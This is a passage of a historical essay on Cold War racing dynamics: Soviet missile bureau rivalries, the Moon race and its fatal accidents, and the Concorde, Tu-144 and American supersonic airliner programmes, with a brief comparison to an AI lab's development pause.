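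The Soviet race could also be dangerous for the people who worked on it. In October 1960 Yangel's new R-16 missile exploded before its first test flight and killed nearly 90 people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Engineers had been repairing the missile on its launch pad without draining the fuel. This haste arose without a private company or an investor, though it's hard to say how much of it came from fear of the United States, how much from competition with Korolev, and how much from an impatient commander.

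A strong leader could settle such contests. In September 1964 Nikita Khrushchev watched a test of Chelomei's UR-200 missile and also saw its competitor, Yangel's R-36. According to RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet rocketry, he then cancelled the UR-200, even though his own son worked for Chelomei.

Khrushchev's successors found it harder to choose between rival missile proposals. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes a dispute of the late 1960s and early 1970s that participants called the "small civil war". The Soviet Union's existing missiles would probably not survive an American attack, so they were useful mainly for striking first. Leaders had to decide whether to keep relying on them or build missiles that could survive and strike back. Yangel proposed new missiles in stronger silos, while Chelomei offered cheaper ones that would fit existing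 silos. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, called a meeting at his holiday home to resolve the argument.

The Soviet government chose missiles with multiple warheads in stronger silos, but it approved three types at once, carrying four, six and usually eight warheads. Podvig concludes that it approved all three largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on rebuilding silos. The government was reacting to the United States when it sought missiles that could survive an attack, but domestic politics had more to do with the number of types.

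*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents similar evidence from interviews that a Pentagon contractor held in the early 1990s for a study it completed in 1995. Former Soviet officials described an "internal arms race" among design bureaus and said that industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces wanted. One general complained that the enemy had taken over the armed forces when a defence industry leader became defence minister.

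In the same interviews, virtually all the former Soviet officials said they had believed that America was preparing for a first strike. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that industry had such a decisive influence on the size of Soviet missile forces. The Black Vault, which publishes released government records, summarises related interviews more cautiously and presents many Soviet weapons decisions as compromises between the military, the party and industry. Podvig relies mainly on Katayev's papers, and the contractor also interviewed Katayev, so the agreement between Podvig's account and the contractor's is weaker evidence than it seems.

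Katayev denies that real competition existed in the Soviet arms industry, which seems to contradict Siddiqi, but they are partly describing different stages. Designers competed hard to get a new weapon approved. Once production began, a factory had little reason to improve quality or reduce costs, because the state would not let it fail. At one plant, Katayev writes, an old man checked whether tank guns were straight by looking through the barrel, and production stopped when he was ill. The difference between these stages partly settles the disagreement between Cliff and Mandel over foreign pressure on the Soviet economy. The pressure was strong enough to produce new missiles, but it didn't make factories efficient.

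### Factories that needed another order

Arms makers can also keep a race going because they need work for their factories. Kurth (1984) compared strategic, bureaucratic, democratic and economic explanations for the main American weapons purchases under Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon. His own economic explanation includes two imperatives. Under the "follow-on" imperative, when a large contract is about to end, the government gives the company a new one, often for a similar weapon, to keep the production line and its skilled workers together. Under the "bail-out" imperative, the government places orders to rescue a company in financial trouble.

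Lockheed, for example, built the Navy's Polaris, Poseidon and Trident missiles one after another. This fits Kurth's argument, but it also fits a strategic explanation, in which the Navy wanted better missiles as Soviet forces improved and Lockheed had the most experience building them. Stronger evidence for Kurth's argument would be an order that arrived just as a factory ran out of work, when the threat had not changed.

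Soviet factories needed follow-on orders too. According to Katayev, officials sometimes approved production just to keep a plant busy, because they thought this was cheaper than rebuilding lost skills after a break. The arms industry also had to raise its total output by at least 2 to 3 percent a year, so factories kept making some weapons after the military had enough. When people proposed cutting the number of missiles, defence industry officials objected that workers would lose their jobs. The minority of the Nye Committee had predicted something similar about government arms factories in 1936.

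State ownership therefore removed the shareholders but not the pressure for new orders. It may have made that pressure worse in one respect, because Soviet directors knew that orders would keep coming, whereas an American company could lose a contract and close a production line. Katayev says that nobody tried to work out how many weapons the army really needed.

### The missile gap and later false alarms

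Sputnik convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was about to build far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American intelligence agencies had little idea how many missiles the Soviets had, and Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production. In his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap".

In June 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25, after spy satellites provided more photographs. The United States was in fact ahead. Khrushchev admitted years later that the R-7 had been only a "symbolic counterthreat" to the United States, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

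The early Soviet missile, the R-7, was also a poor weapon. Siddiqi writes that its first versions took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch. Time's *On Soviet Missile Development* summarises Khrushchev's recollection that talking with Korolev had made him worry that an enemy could destroy the missile before it left the ground. Khrushchev's boasts hid this weakness but gave the United States a reason to build more missiles.

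Private missile makers gained from the scare, but they did not write the secret intelligence estimates. Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. The Air Force wanted money for missiles, so it was a little like Mulliner, the arms maker who warned of German naval expansion in 1909. A government department, like a company, can have an interest in exaggerating a foreign threat.

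The build-up continued after the mistake was corrected. By the late 1960s the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place. The Soviet force grew from a few dozen intercontinental missiles to more than 1,250 by 1970, according to the records that Podvig found. Former Soviet officials told interviewers from the Pentagon contractor that they had wanted more missiles because they thought the United States was trying to stay ahead. The American build-up, a response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist, had left the Soviet Union behind.

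The United States overestimated Soviet missiles again in the late 1970s. Many officials and outside experts feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles. Podvig compared American estimates with Soviet records:

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the missiles that appeared in the late 1970s | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 400 metres |
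| Pressure the strongest silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 pounds per square inch |
| Warheads on intercontinental missiles in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200 to 6,500 planned |

Accuracy here means the distance from the target within which half the warheads should land. The American forecast of 10,000 warheads assumed that the Soviet Union would ignore the limits in SALT II, a 1979 arms control treaty. Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability never existed, and that Soviet forces did not come close to the predicted ability to destroy American silos until 1991. Fear of it still helped justify two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and later the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down attacking missiles.

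American analysts saw the Soviet Union build one missile after another and concluded that it wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. Podvig thinks the programme grew mainly because nobody in Moscow could restrain the arms industry. Domestic rivalry can therefore intensify rivalry between countries, since foreigners see the extra weapons but not the bargaining that produced them.

### How much private contractors could explain

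The Soviet record is hard to reconcile with the idea that an arms race depends on private profit. The Soviet Union had no private arms makers, yet it built thousands of nuclear weapons, ran rival programmes, and made some weapons that its own armed forces didn't want. Cliff was right that a foreign threat could keep a state-owned economy arming, but he paid less attention to the designers and factory directors who pushed for more weapons than the threat required.

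American companies may still have sped up the arms race. The United States usually introduced new weapons first, and companies helped to promote them. In Richardson's terms, their lobbying would raise g in the United States and lead to more arms in both countries. If the American government had owned its missile builders, it might have ordered fewer duplicates, and the Soviet Union might have had less to copy. But public ownership might not have had this effect, because publicly owned laboratories and the armed services also promoted new weapons, and Soviet directors found ways to demand orders even though they owned no shares.

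The Soviet arms build-up slowed when the government's aims changed. In 1987, as relations with the United States improved and the Soviet economy struggled, Mikhail Gorbachev's government adopted a doctrine of "defence sufficiency". Katayev calls it the country's first attempt to work out how many weapons it needed. Military orders fell, and defence plants, which the state still owned, made more consumer goods.

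## The Moon race as a contest for prestige

The United States and the Soviet Union had a military reason to keep up with each other in missiles, but putting people on the Moon had almost no military use, and nobody expected to make money there. The Moon race is the best-known example of a prestige race, which is run mainly for standing in the eyes of others. Both governments spent heavily on it and took risks that killed people, although neither country's survival depended on the result.

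### How Kennedy chose the Moon

President John F. Kennedy at first delayed a decision on a Moon landing because the estimated cost of more than $20 billion seemed too high, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. But on April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth, and a week later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. On April 20, in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip round the Moon or a landing on it. He also asked whether any other space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win", and whether people were working on the existing programmes 24 hours a day.

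Kennedy's advisers looked for a contest in which the Soviet head start would matter least. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, saw no chance of beating the Soviets to a space laboratory for several people, because their flights had already shown the necessary ability (Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*). A Moon landing needed a far bigger rocket than either country had, so both would start almost level. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun (1961), in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, thought America had "an excellent chance" of landing first. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, agreed that a landing was the first dramatic project the country could win. In May, Kennedy publicly set the goal of a landing by the end of the decade.

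Kennedy was blunter in private. In November 1962 he met James Webb, the head of NASA, to discuss spending about $400 million more to bring the landing forward by up to six months. According to Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Webb wanted American "preeminence in space" as a whole, including science. Kennedy replied that the Moon programme was "in a sense a race" and that the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system". He said he would not otherwise spend such sums, because he was "not that interested in space".

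Private companies were pushing for speed too. McDonnell, which built the two-man Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month on it, but Webb allowed $16 million. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on a rocket stage for which NASA had planned 3,900. Webb suspected that McDonnell wanted to keep its engineers busy and sell spacecraft to the Air Force, and he thought a crash programme would waste money and might even take longer. Kennedy did not ask Congress for the extra $400 million. The companies' wish for more work had limited influence because they had a single customer, which could refuse.

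The United States also began racing to the Moon before the Soviet Union did. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* notes that in late 1962 there was no solid evidence of a Soviet programme to land people on the Moon. Soviet leaders had not committed to one and did not think the Americans were serious. They approved a programme only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's announcement. A government can therefore race for years because of what it expects a rival to do, and Rendall and colleagues worry about this in American policy towards China.

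The United States spent $25.8 billion on Apollo, its Moon programme, between 1960 and 1973. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts this at about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 percent in 1966. It has averaged 0.71 percent since the 1970s, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA budget*.

### Voskhod and the risk of being first

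The Soviet Union had its own deadlines, and one of the first was meant to upstage Gemini. In early 1964 Korolev, who designed spacecraft as well as missiles, was ordered to fly three people in a capsule based on Vostok, which had carried Gagarin alone. Three men in pressure suits would not fit, so they flew without suits. The designers also removed the ejection seat. The rocket-powered escape system meant to replace it was not ready in time, so the crew had no way to survive a rocket failure in the first 25 to 44 seconds after lift-off. In *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi (2000) quotes the design plan, which called a rescue in this period "difficult", and remarks that "impossible" would have been more accurate.

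In September 1964, a parachute hatch jammed during a drop test and the test capsule crashed. Five weeks later, on October 12, Voskhod 1 took off with Vladimir Komarov, Konstantin Feoktistov and Boris Yegorov aboard. RussianSpaceWeb's *The USSR launches world's first space crew* points out that even a small air leak would have killed them. They landed safely the next day, five months before the first crewed Gemini flight.

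Western writers usually blamed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for Voskhod. Korolev's deputy, Vasily Mishin, said Khrushchev had ordered the flight by telephone, but Khrushchev's son said it was Korolev's own idea. Siddiqi thinks someone in the party or government probably gave the order, but doubts it was Khrushchev. He also thinks the work was less rushed than is often claimed, because the designers had already planned many of the changes for longer Vostok flights, and they added a backup engine for returning from orbit. But the evidence is clear that they accepted the risks of flying without spacesuits or an escape system in order to put three people in orbit that year.

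### The Apollo 1 fire

Kennedy's deadline also changed how NASA tested its rockets. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of its crewed programme, calculated that at the current pace the first landing might not come until 1971. He decided to test all the stages of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, together on each flight instead of adding them one at a time. He also cut its planned uncrewed flights from six to three, and NASA eventually flew two. These changes saved years but gave engineers fewer chances to find faults before astronauts were aboard.

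The first Apollo deaths happened on the ground on January 27, 1967, when fire broke out in the spacecraft where Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so pressure from the fire held it shut, and all three men died.

NASA's review board never found the exact source of the fire, but thought an electrical fault was the most likely cause. It criticised the wiring, the amount of flammable material in the cabin, and the poor means of escape. Nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

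Haste explains only part of this. NASA had used pure oxygen in all its earlier crewed programmes because one gas needed simpler and lighter equipment than two, and years without a fire had made the danger easy to overlook. The bad workmanship is easier to connect with the schedule. More than a year before the fire, Apollo's programme director had complained to the builder, North American Aviation, about poor quality and late deliveries, and the rehearsal took place less than four weeks before the planned launch.

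NASA then kept its astronauts on the ground for more than 20 months. It built a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. A simple theory of racing would not predict such a long pause. But, like Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026, the pause set NASA back less than its length suggests. Uncrewed tests continued, and the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, was not ready for a landing until summer 1969. NASA concludes that the lunar module determined the date of the landing, and that extra money could not have made it ready sooner.

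### Soyuz 1 in the records and in legend

In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, who supervised Soviet cosmonaut training, implied on Polish radio that haste had killed the American Apollo crew and that the Soviet programme was not being rushed. Six weeks later the Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1, which crashed on its return and killed the only cosmonaut aboard, Vladimir Komarov.

Engineers had attempted three uncrewed flights of the new Soyuz spacecraft, and only one capsule had come back from space. Another had never left the ground because its escape rocket fired on the launch pad, causing an explosion that killed an officer. The capsule that returned had a hole in its base that would have killed a crew. According to Siddiqi's history for NASA, the engineers strengthened the heat shield and then debated whether to run another uncrewed test. Most recommended going straight to a crewed flight, but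 at least one department head objected that the new shield had not been tested enough.

The plan was also ambitious, with two Soyuz craft docking and two cosmonauts climbing from one to the other in open space. The hatch was too narrow for a man wearing his life-support pack on his back. Mishin, who had taken over after Korolev's death in 1966, refused to enlarge it on the first few craft because that would have taken months. The cosmonauts therefore had to wear the packs at their waists. A week before the launch, Kamanin wrote in his diary that he had no confidence in the flight, although he could find no strong grounds to stop it.

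Komarov took off alone on April 23. One of his solar panels failed to open, two of the three systems for pointing the craft stopped working, and officials cancelled the second launch. He steered the craft into position by hand, a manoeuvre nobody had trained for, and fired the engine to come home. Then the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute could not fill with air, and the capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

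The official inquiry concluded that air pressure had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. Siddiqi thinks another explanation is more likely. Before the flight, technicians had baked a protective coating onto the craft and apparently left the parachute containers uncovered, so the coating made the inside of the containers rough. The second Soyuz had gone through the same process, so all four cosmonauts would probably have died if the mission had gone to plan. Another uncrewed flight might have revealed the fault, but only if technicians had prepared that capsule in the same way.

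Several well-known stories about the flight have much weaker support:

- **Komarov died screaming at the people who had sent him.** This comes from a popular book that *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* criticises, drawing on historians of the Soviet programme. According to Siddiqi, those who heard Komarov's last transmissions described him as calm.
- **The Communist Party forced the launch over Mishin's objections.** An engineer who had emigrated repeated this as a rumour. The records show that Mishin recommended the flight, and that he still hoped to launch the second craft when others wanted to bring Komarov home.
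- **The cosmonauts were unwilling victims.** Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* reports that, according to Mishin's notes, Komarov himself had been pressing to start flying crews as soon as possible.

There was still political pressure. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions, and the May Day holiday was approaching. Mishin later complained that officials were always shouting "Let's go", but insisted that no supervisor would have approved a system he did not trust. He had a reputation to protect, so his denial is weak evidence. Siddiqi blames a culture that accepted high risks for political goals, and thinks the designers may have feared for their jobs even without a direct order.

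### Why one owner ran several Moon programmes

The rivalries among the state's missile designers continued in its space programme, where four designers had competing plans:

| Designer | What he proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Korolev | The giant N1 rocket, with a craft to land on the Moon | The government approved the landing in August 1964 |
| Chelomei | A one-man craft to fly round the Moon, on his own UR-500 rocket | The same decree approved it, but the government dropped the craft in 1965 and kept the rocket |
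| Yangel | Another large rocket, the R-56 | The government cancelled it in June 1964 |
| Glushko | Engines for the N1 that burned toxic fuels, which were easy to store | Korolev refused them, and Chelomei used one in the UR-500 |

Valentin Glushko was the Soviet Union's most experienced designer of large rocket engines. After he and Korolev quarreled over fuel, Korolev had to turn to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau mostly made aircraft engines. Siddiqi reports that engineers fired a smaller predecessor of the N1's engine 57 times in the first eleven months of 1962, and that only eight firings were completely successful.

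No single Soviet body had both the authority to choose one plan and the money to carry it out. The party and government issued decrees, several ministries and commissions supervised the work, and the Ministry of Defence paid for much of it without wanting to go to the Moon. In May 1964 Korolev drafted a letter complaining that the ministry had cut that year's funding for building the N1's launch site from 11 million roubles to 4 million. Construction was about to stop. He warned that the Americans might land in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. Korolev badly wanted to beat the Americans, but he also wanted to save his rocket. Like a missile designer or a company seeking government help, he therefore had a reason to stress the foreign threat.

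In 1965 Korolev proposed merging the flight round the Moon with the landing programme. When officials inspected the rival bureaus that September, Chelomei's engineers showed them wooden models of their spacecraft, while Korolev's showed them at least ten metal ones. The government then put a spacecraft from Korolev's bureau on Chelomei's rocket, but kept the two programmes separate because it wanted a flight round the Moon in time for the anniversary. Korolev chose a heavier guidance system from an old ally for that spacecraft, although his own engineers had warned that it would delay the work by two or three years.

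The United States did almost the reverse. Private companies built nearly all the equipment for Apollo, but NASA chose one plan, controlled the money, and told each company what to build. NASA had quarrels too, and its head of crewed flight resigned in 1963 after a long dispute with Webb. But Boeing could not start its own Moon programme with government money, so unified control mattered more than whether the builders were public or private.

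### The N1 failures and Apollo 8

The N1 flew four times without a crew between February 1969 and November 1972, and failed every time. On July 3, 1969, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 left for the Moon, the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The first stage had 30 engines, but the designers never fired the whole stage on the ground because a test stand would have taken too much time and money. NASA did test complete Saturn V first stages this way. The Soviet designers were in a hurry, but they had also started late and had far less money than NASA, so deadline pressure explains only part of the failure.

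NASA took one of its biggest risks in December 1968, when Apollo 8 carried three astronauts into orbit around the Moon. It was the first crewed flight of the Saturn V. On the rocket's previous flight, in April, two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart. The lunar module was late, so Apollo 8 flew without one and had no backup for the engine that would bring the crew home. In 1970 the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion by using their lunar module as a lifeboat.

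American intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might soon send people round the Moon, and in September an uncrewed Soviet craft made the trip with tortoises aboard. But NASA's engineers also had technical reasons for Apollo 8. Waiting for the lunar module would have wasted months in which they could have tested navigation and communication at lunar distance. They traced the faults from April, tested the repairs on the ground, and confirmed the plan only after astronauts had flown the redesigned spacecraft in Earth orbit.

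The Soviet Union could have tried to send cosmonauts to the Moon first, but in November another of its uncrewed craft lost cabin pressure on the way back and crashed. Soviet officials kept their cosmonauts on the ground and let Apollo 8 go first. They had also waited 18 months after Komarov's death before flying another crew. Both governments probably took greater risks than they would have without a rival, but both stopped when the danger became obvious.

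### Kennedy's offer to go together

Kennedy twice suggested turning the race into a joint project. He raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the American goal, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. By September 1963 Kennedy was worried about the cost. In a recording that the JFK Library (2011) released, he told Webb that without some military use the programme would "look like a stunt". Two days later he proposed a joint Moon expedition in a speech to the United Nations.

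It is hard to know how serious Kennedy was about a joint Moon landing. The offer would have made him look peaceful even if the Soviets refused, and the two countries could also have split the cost. Khrushchev again showed little enthusiasm, Kennedy died two months later, and Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. Still, Kennedy was willing to share the landing with the country he was trying to beat, while no American president made a similar offer to build long-range missiles with the Soviet Union.

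### How the race ended

American spending began to fall well before anyone landed on the Moon. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* gives NASA's budget in the dollars of each year:

| Fiscal year | NASA's budget |
|---|---|
| 1963 | $3.7 billion |
| 1965 | $5.3 billion |
| 1967 | $5.0 billion |
| 1969 | $4.0 billion |
| 1970 | $3.7 billion |

NASA's budget fell by 24 percent between 1965 and 1969. The Planetary Society explains that large projects usually cost most while engineers are still developing the equipment, so this fall doesn't prove that Congress had lost interest. The war in Vietnam was also taking money. But no new goal on the same scale followed the landing in July 1969. NASA cancelled its last planned Moon missions, and Apollo ended after six landings.

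A race for prestige is easier to end than a race for security. Everybody could see who had reached the Moon first, and no later Soviet success could change that, so the United States didn't have to keep spending to remain the winner. A lead in missiles lasts only as long as a country keeps building them. Losing was also embarrassing for the Soviet Union but not dangerous. Its government hid its landing programme, denied having raced, and turned to space stations, where it could again be first. A country that falls far behind in weapons can't remove the danger by succeeding at something else. Rivals can also share prestige, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when their crews met in orbit in 1975.

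Soviet designers kept working on the N1 rocket for almost five years after Apollo 11. They stopped in 1974, when Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau and shelved the rocket he had quarrelled over in the early 1960s.

The military side of the space race also outlasted the contest for the Moon. In the mid-1960s the US Air Force was planning a crewed station to photograph the Soviet Union. In his history for NASA, Siddiqi writes that the Soviet Union started Chelomei's Almaz station partly because it feared the American plan and partly because it wanted a crewed spy station of its own. The United States cancelled its station in June 1969, a month before the Moon landing. The Soviet Union continued with Almaz and flew crews to it in the 1970s.

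## Supersonic airliners and how a state race can be left

The Moon race ended because one side won it. In a related contest of the same years, to build an airliner that flew faster than sound, one competitor dropped out while the others carried on. Three programmes pursued the same goal:

| | Concorde | Tu-144 | American supersonic transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | The British Aircraft Corporation, which was private, and Sud Aviation, which the French state owned | A Soviet design bureau and factory, both state-owned | Boeing, a private company |
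| Who paid | The British and French governments, in equal shares | The Soviet state | Mostly the US government |
| Prize sought | Prestige, a place in the airliner market and, for Britain, closer ties with Europe | Prestige and faster travel across a huge country | Continued leadership in airliners, with the jobs and exports it brought |
| How it ended | Two airlines flew it from 1976 to 2003 | Passenger flights ended in 1978 and production in 1983 | Congress refused further money in 1971 |

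### The treaty Britain could not leave

British ministers first wanted to build the aircraft with the United States, but American officials turned them down. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) argues that this refusal and Britain's wish to join the Common Market pushed Britain towards France.

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) draws on government files and the recollections of people who worked on the project. When the British cabinet discussed the plan in November 1962, a committee of ministers reported that it made no sense on normal economic grounds. Neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, Britain's state-owned long-distance airline, would risk their own money on it. An official who was present recalled that the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter by saying, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone."

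The two governments signed a treaty on November 29. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) has seven short articles. The countries agreed to share work, spending and sales proceeds equally, but the treaty has no provision for either to withdraw. The omission was deliberate. Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who did most of the negotiating, later said that nobody could begin such a large project with the French by assuming it would stop. A Foreign Office lawyer had heard from her colleagues that a withdrawal clause was left out because the French usually backed out.

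Britain tried to leave the Concorde project in 1964. That October a new Labour government, short of foreign currency, announced within ten days of taking office that it wanted to re-examine Concorde. It had not consulted France or its own aviation minister, Roy Jenkins. Jenkins told parliament that the treaty did not provide for any payment on termination (Hansard, 1964). But the government's lawyers warned that France could sue at the international court in The Hague, and that Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million. That was more than the £150 to £170 million that the whole aircraft had been expected in 1962 to cost to develop. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, ministers concluded that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In January 1965 the government gave in and stayed in the project.

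France might not have sued. Jenkins later heard strong hints, which he could not verify, that the French would have accepted cancellation if Britain had held out a little longer. He thought a confidential approach could have ended the project quietly. But Handel Davies, a British official who knew his French counterparts well, had no doubt that they were ready to go to court, though French ministers would have made the final decision.

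Every three to six months, British ministers again considered cancelling Concorde. By early 1974 officials from both countries agreed that the market for it had virtually disappeared. That July the British prime minister and the French president took about fifteen minutes to agree to finish the 16 production aircraft already under way and build no more. The total cost to the two governments rose to more than £1,700 million, about ten times the original estimate. Only the two countries' national airlines bought Concordes, and in 1979 the British government let British Airways write off what it had paid.

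### Pan Am's order and Kennedy's decision

The Anglo-French Concorde project was very useful to Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), who wanted an American supersonic airliner. *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program* (Horwitch, 1982) quotes his warnings to President Kennedy in November 1962 that a successful Concorde could eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and that a future president might have to fly in a foreign aircraft. Halaby later recalled that Kennedy asked about the British and French at every meeting and swore to beat de Gaulle.

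Pan American then added to the pressure. In spring 1963 its president, Juan Trippe, told senior officials that he planned to order six Concordes, although he would have preferred a bigger and faster American aircraft. This worried Vice President Johnson, who had already recommended an American programme. Kennedy quickly approved the programme, but Trippe announced his order on June 4, the day before Kennedy was due to speak. Kennedy was furious, and complained about Trippe to his treasury secretary in a telephone call that IrishCentral quotes. The next day he promised an airliner "superior to that being built in any other country in the world", in a passage that Time says he had added to his prepared speech.

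Trippe's order probably affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself, because the FAA had been studying the idea since 1960. Trippe had little faith in Concorde. In 1966 he told a government committee that his orders were "a sort of an insurance program" in case the American aircraft came late. He feared that other airlines would have supersonic aircraft and his would not. His precaution against competing airlines therefore helped persuade the president that the United States was losing to foreign governments.

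Competition between manufacturers would not have produced the aircraft without the government. Kennedy wanted the companies to pay a quarter of the development costs, but they objected. He asked two financiers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, to review the question, and they recommended reducing the companies' share to a tenth.

### Why American officials refused to hurry

Some American officials doubted that the country should race at all. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published records, describes a March 1963 survey of ambassadors. George Kennan, then ambassador to Yugoslavia, replied that it was a matter of "supreme unimportance" whether American planes took two hours or six to reach Paris. The State Department advised against shortening the schedule just to win. Black and Osborne thought that a better aircraft could capture most of the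 market even if it arrived two or three years after Concorde.

In 1964 President Johnson set up a committee under his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to oversee the programme. McNamara doubted that the aircraft would ever make money. In 1966 he told the FAA to report anything it was doing differently because of Concorde. In effect, he applied the response test to his own government to stop it reacting to a rival without good reason.

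The FAA had an interest in making Concorde look strong. It gave the committee reports that found few serious problems with the aircraft, while the CIA stressed delays and rising costs. Horwitch concludes that the supposed threat never sped up the American programme but several times helped supporters keep it alive.

In January 1966 Stephen Enke, a Pentagon economist, went to London and Paris to discuss a common rule for slowing both programmes in proportion. He found the British resigned to losing money and the French attached to Concorde as a matter of national pride. Somebody leaked his talks to the British press, and no agreement followed.

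Historians disagree about whether the Soviet aircraft mattered to Washington. The Office of the Historian calls the Soviet threat to American prestige a major factor in the original decision. But the National Archives' *What Happened to the American SST?* (2017) finds no sign in McNamara's papers that the Soviet aircraft influenced the programme, and Horwitch says that no senior official took it seriously as a threat to American aviation. Prestige may have mattered more in early 1963 than after McNamara's committee began to study costs.

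### The Tu-144's deadlines and accidents

In 1963 the Soviet government ordered the Tupolev design bureau to fly a supersonic airliner by the end of 1968. The Tu-144 first flew on the last day of that year. Concorde's makers had planned a first flight for February 1968 but repeatedly postponed it to fix problems and test components. Concorde first flew on March 2, 1969, two months after the Tu-144.

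On June 3, 1973, a Tu-144 broke up in the air during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. French investigators working with Soviet experts never established the cause. They suggested that the pilot might have swerved when he saw a French military jet, and that a crew member's camera might then have jammed the controls. Others blame a faulty control system whose safety limits had been removed for the display, or a pilot determined to outdo Concorde. The metals specialist Iosif Fridlyander blamed defects in the aircraft's structure.

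The investigators ruled out a design fault, but both governments had reasons to want that conclusion. The Soviet Union wanted to protect its aircraft's reputation, and France wanted permission to fly Concorde over Soviet territory.

The way the Tu-144 entered service is better evidence of haste. In 1976 an airframe cracked in a ground test at 70 percent of the load it was meant to withstand. Passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata began anyway on November 1, 1977, timed for the sixtieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. In 102 passenger and freight flights, the original production model had more than 226 failures, 80 of them in the air. According to National Archives, the authorities kept passenger flights going despite such problems to give the impression of a regular service.

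On May 23, 1978, a newer version leaked fuel and caught fire on a test flight, and two engineers died in the crash landing. Passenger service ended on June 1, after seven months and only 55 flights.

Test hours give a rough measure of how much the programme rushed:

| Aircraft | Flight testing before passenger service |
|---|---|
| Concorde | About 5,500 hours |
| Tu-144 | About 2,300 hours |
| Boeing 747, which flies below the speed of sound | Less than 1,500 hours |

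The Tu-144 had less than half as much testing as Concorde, but more than an ordinary airliner of the time. Brian Calvert, a Concorde flight manager, thought the rush to get it into the air "exacted a heavy penalty later". But haste better explains why the Tu-144 carried passengers before it was ready than why it was a poor airliner. Its first engines burned so much fuel that it could fly only about 2,500 kilometres, and Western governments would not let Tupolev buy Concorde's electronic engine controls because the controls also had military uses. The 1978 fire broke out in a version with different engines, almost ten years after the rush to make the first flight.

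Concorde's makers also felt they were racing, mainly against the United States, and Owen reports that some people involved blamed the race for hasty decisions. Yet the makers postponed flights and tested their aircraft very thoroughly. Governments can therefore race and waste a lot of money without cutting tests as far as the Soviet Union did.

### How Congress ended the American programme

Boeing won the American design contest in December 1966 with wings that swung back for fast flight. The wings proved too heavy and complicated, so the company gave them up. By then many people opposed the whole idea, saying that the aircraft would lose money and make too much noise near airports, and that its exhaust might damage the ozone layer. Its sonic boom, the shock wave from flying faster than sound, would probably confine it to routes over the sea, which would reduce sales. President Nixon replied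 that the country had to keep its technological lead. In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, he also promised not to start production until the builders had dealt with all environmental concerns.

In December 1970 the Senate voted 52–41 to remove $289.9 million for the project, according to the roll-call database Voteview. The House of Representatives had approved the money, so the two chambers agreed to pay for the work only until the following March. On March 18, 1971, the House voted 217–204 to cut the funding, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971).

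Supporters now needed the Senate to restore the money. Time's *How the SST Died* describes Nixon telephoning a wavering Republican senator to plead for his vote. On March 24 the Senate refused by 51 votes to 46, and three switched votes would have reversed the result. An attempt to revive the project in May failed 58–37. The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reports that senators then voted 92–3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it.

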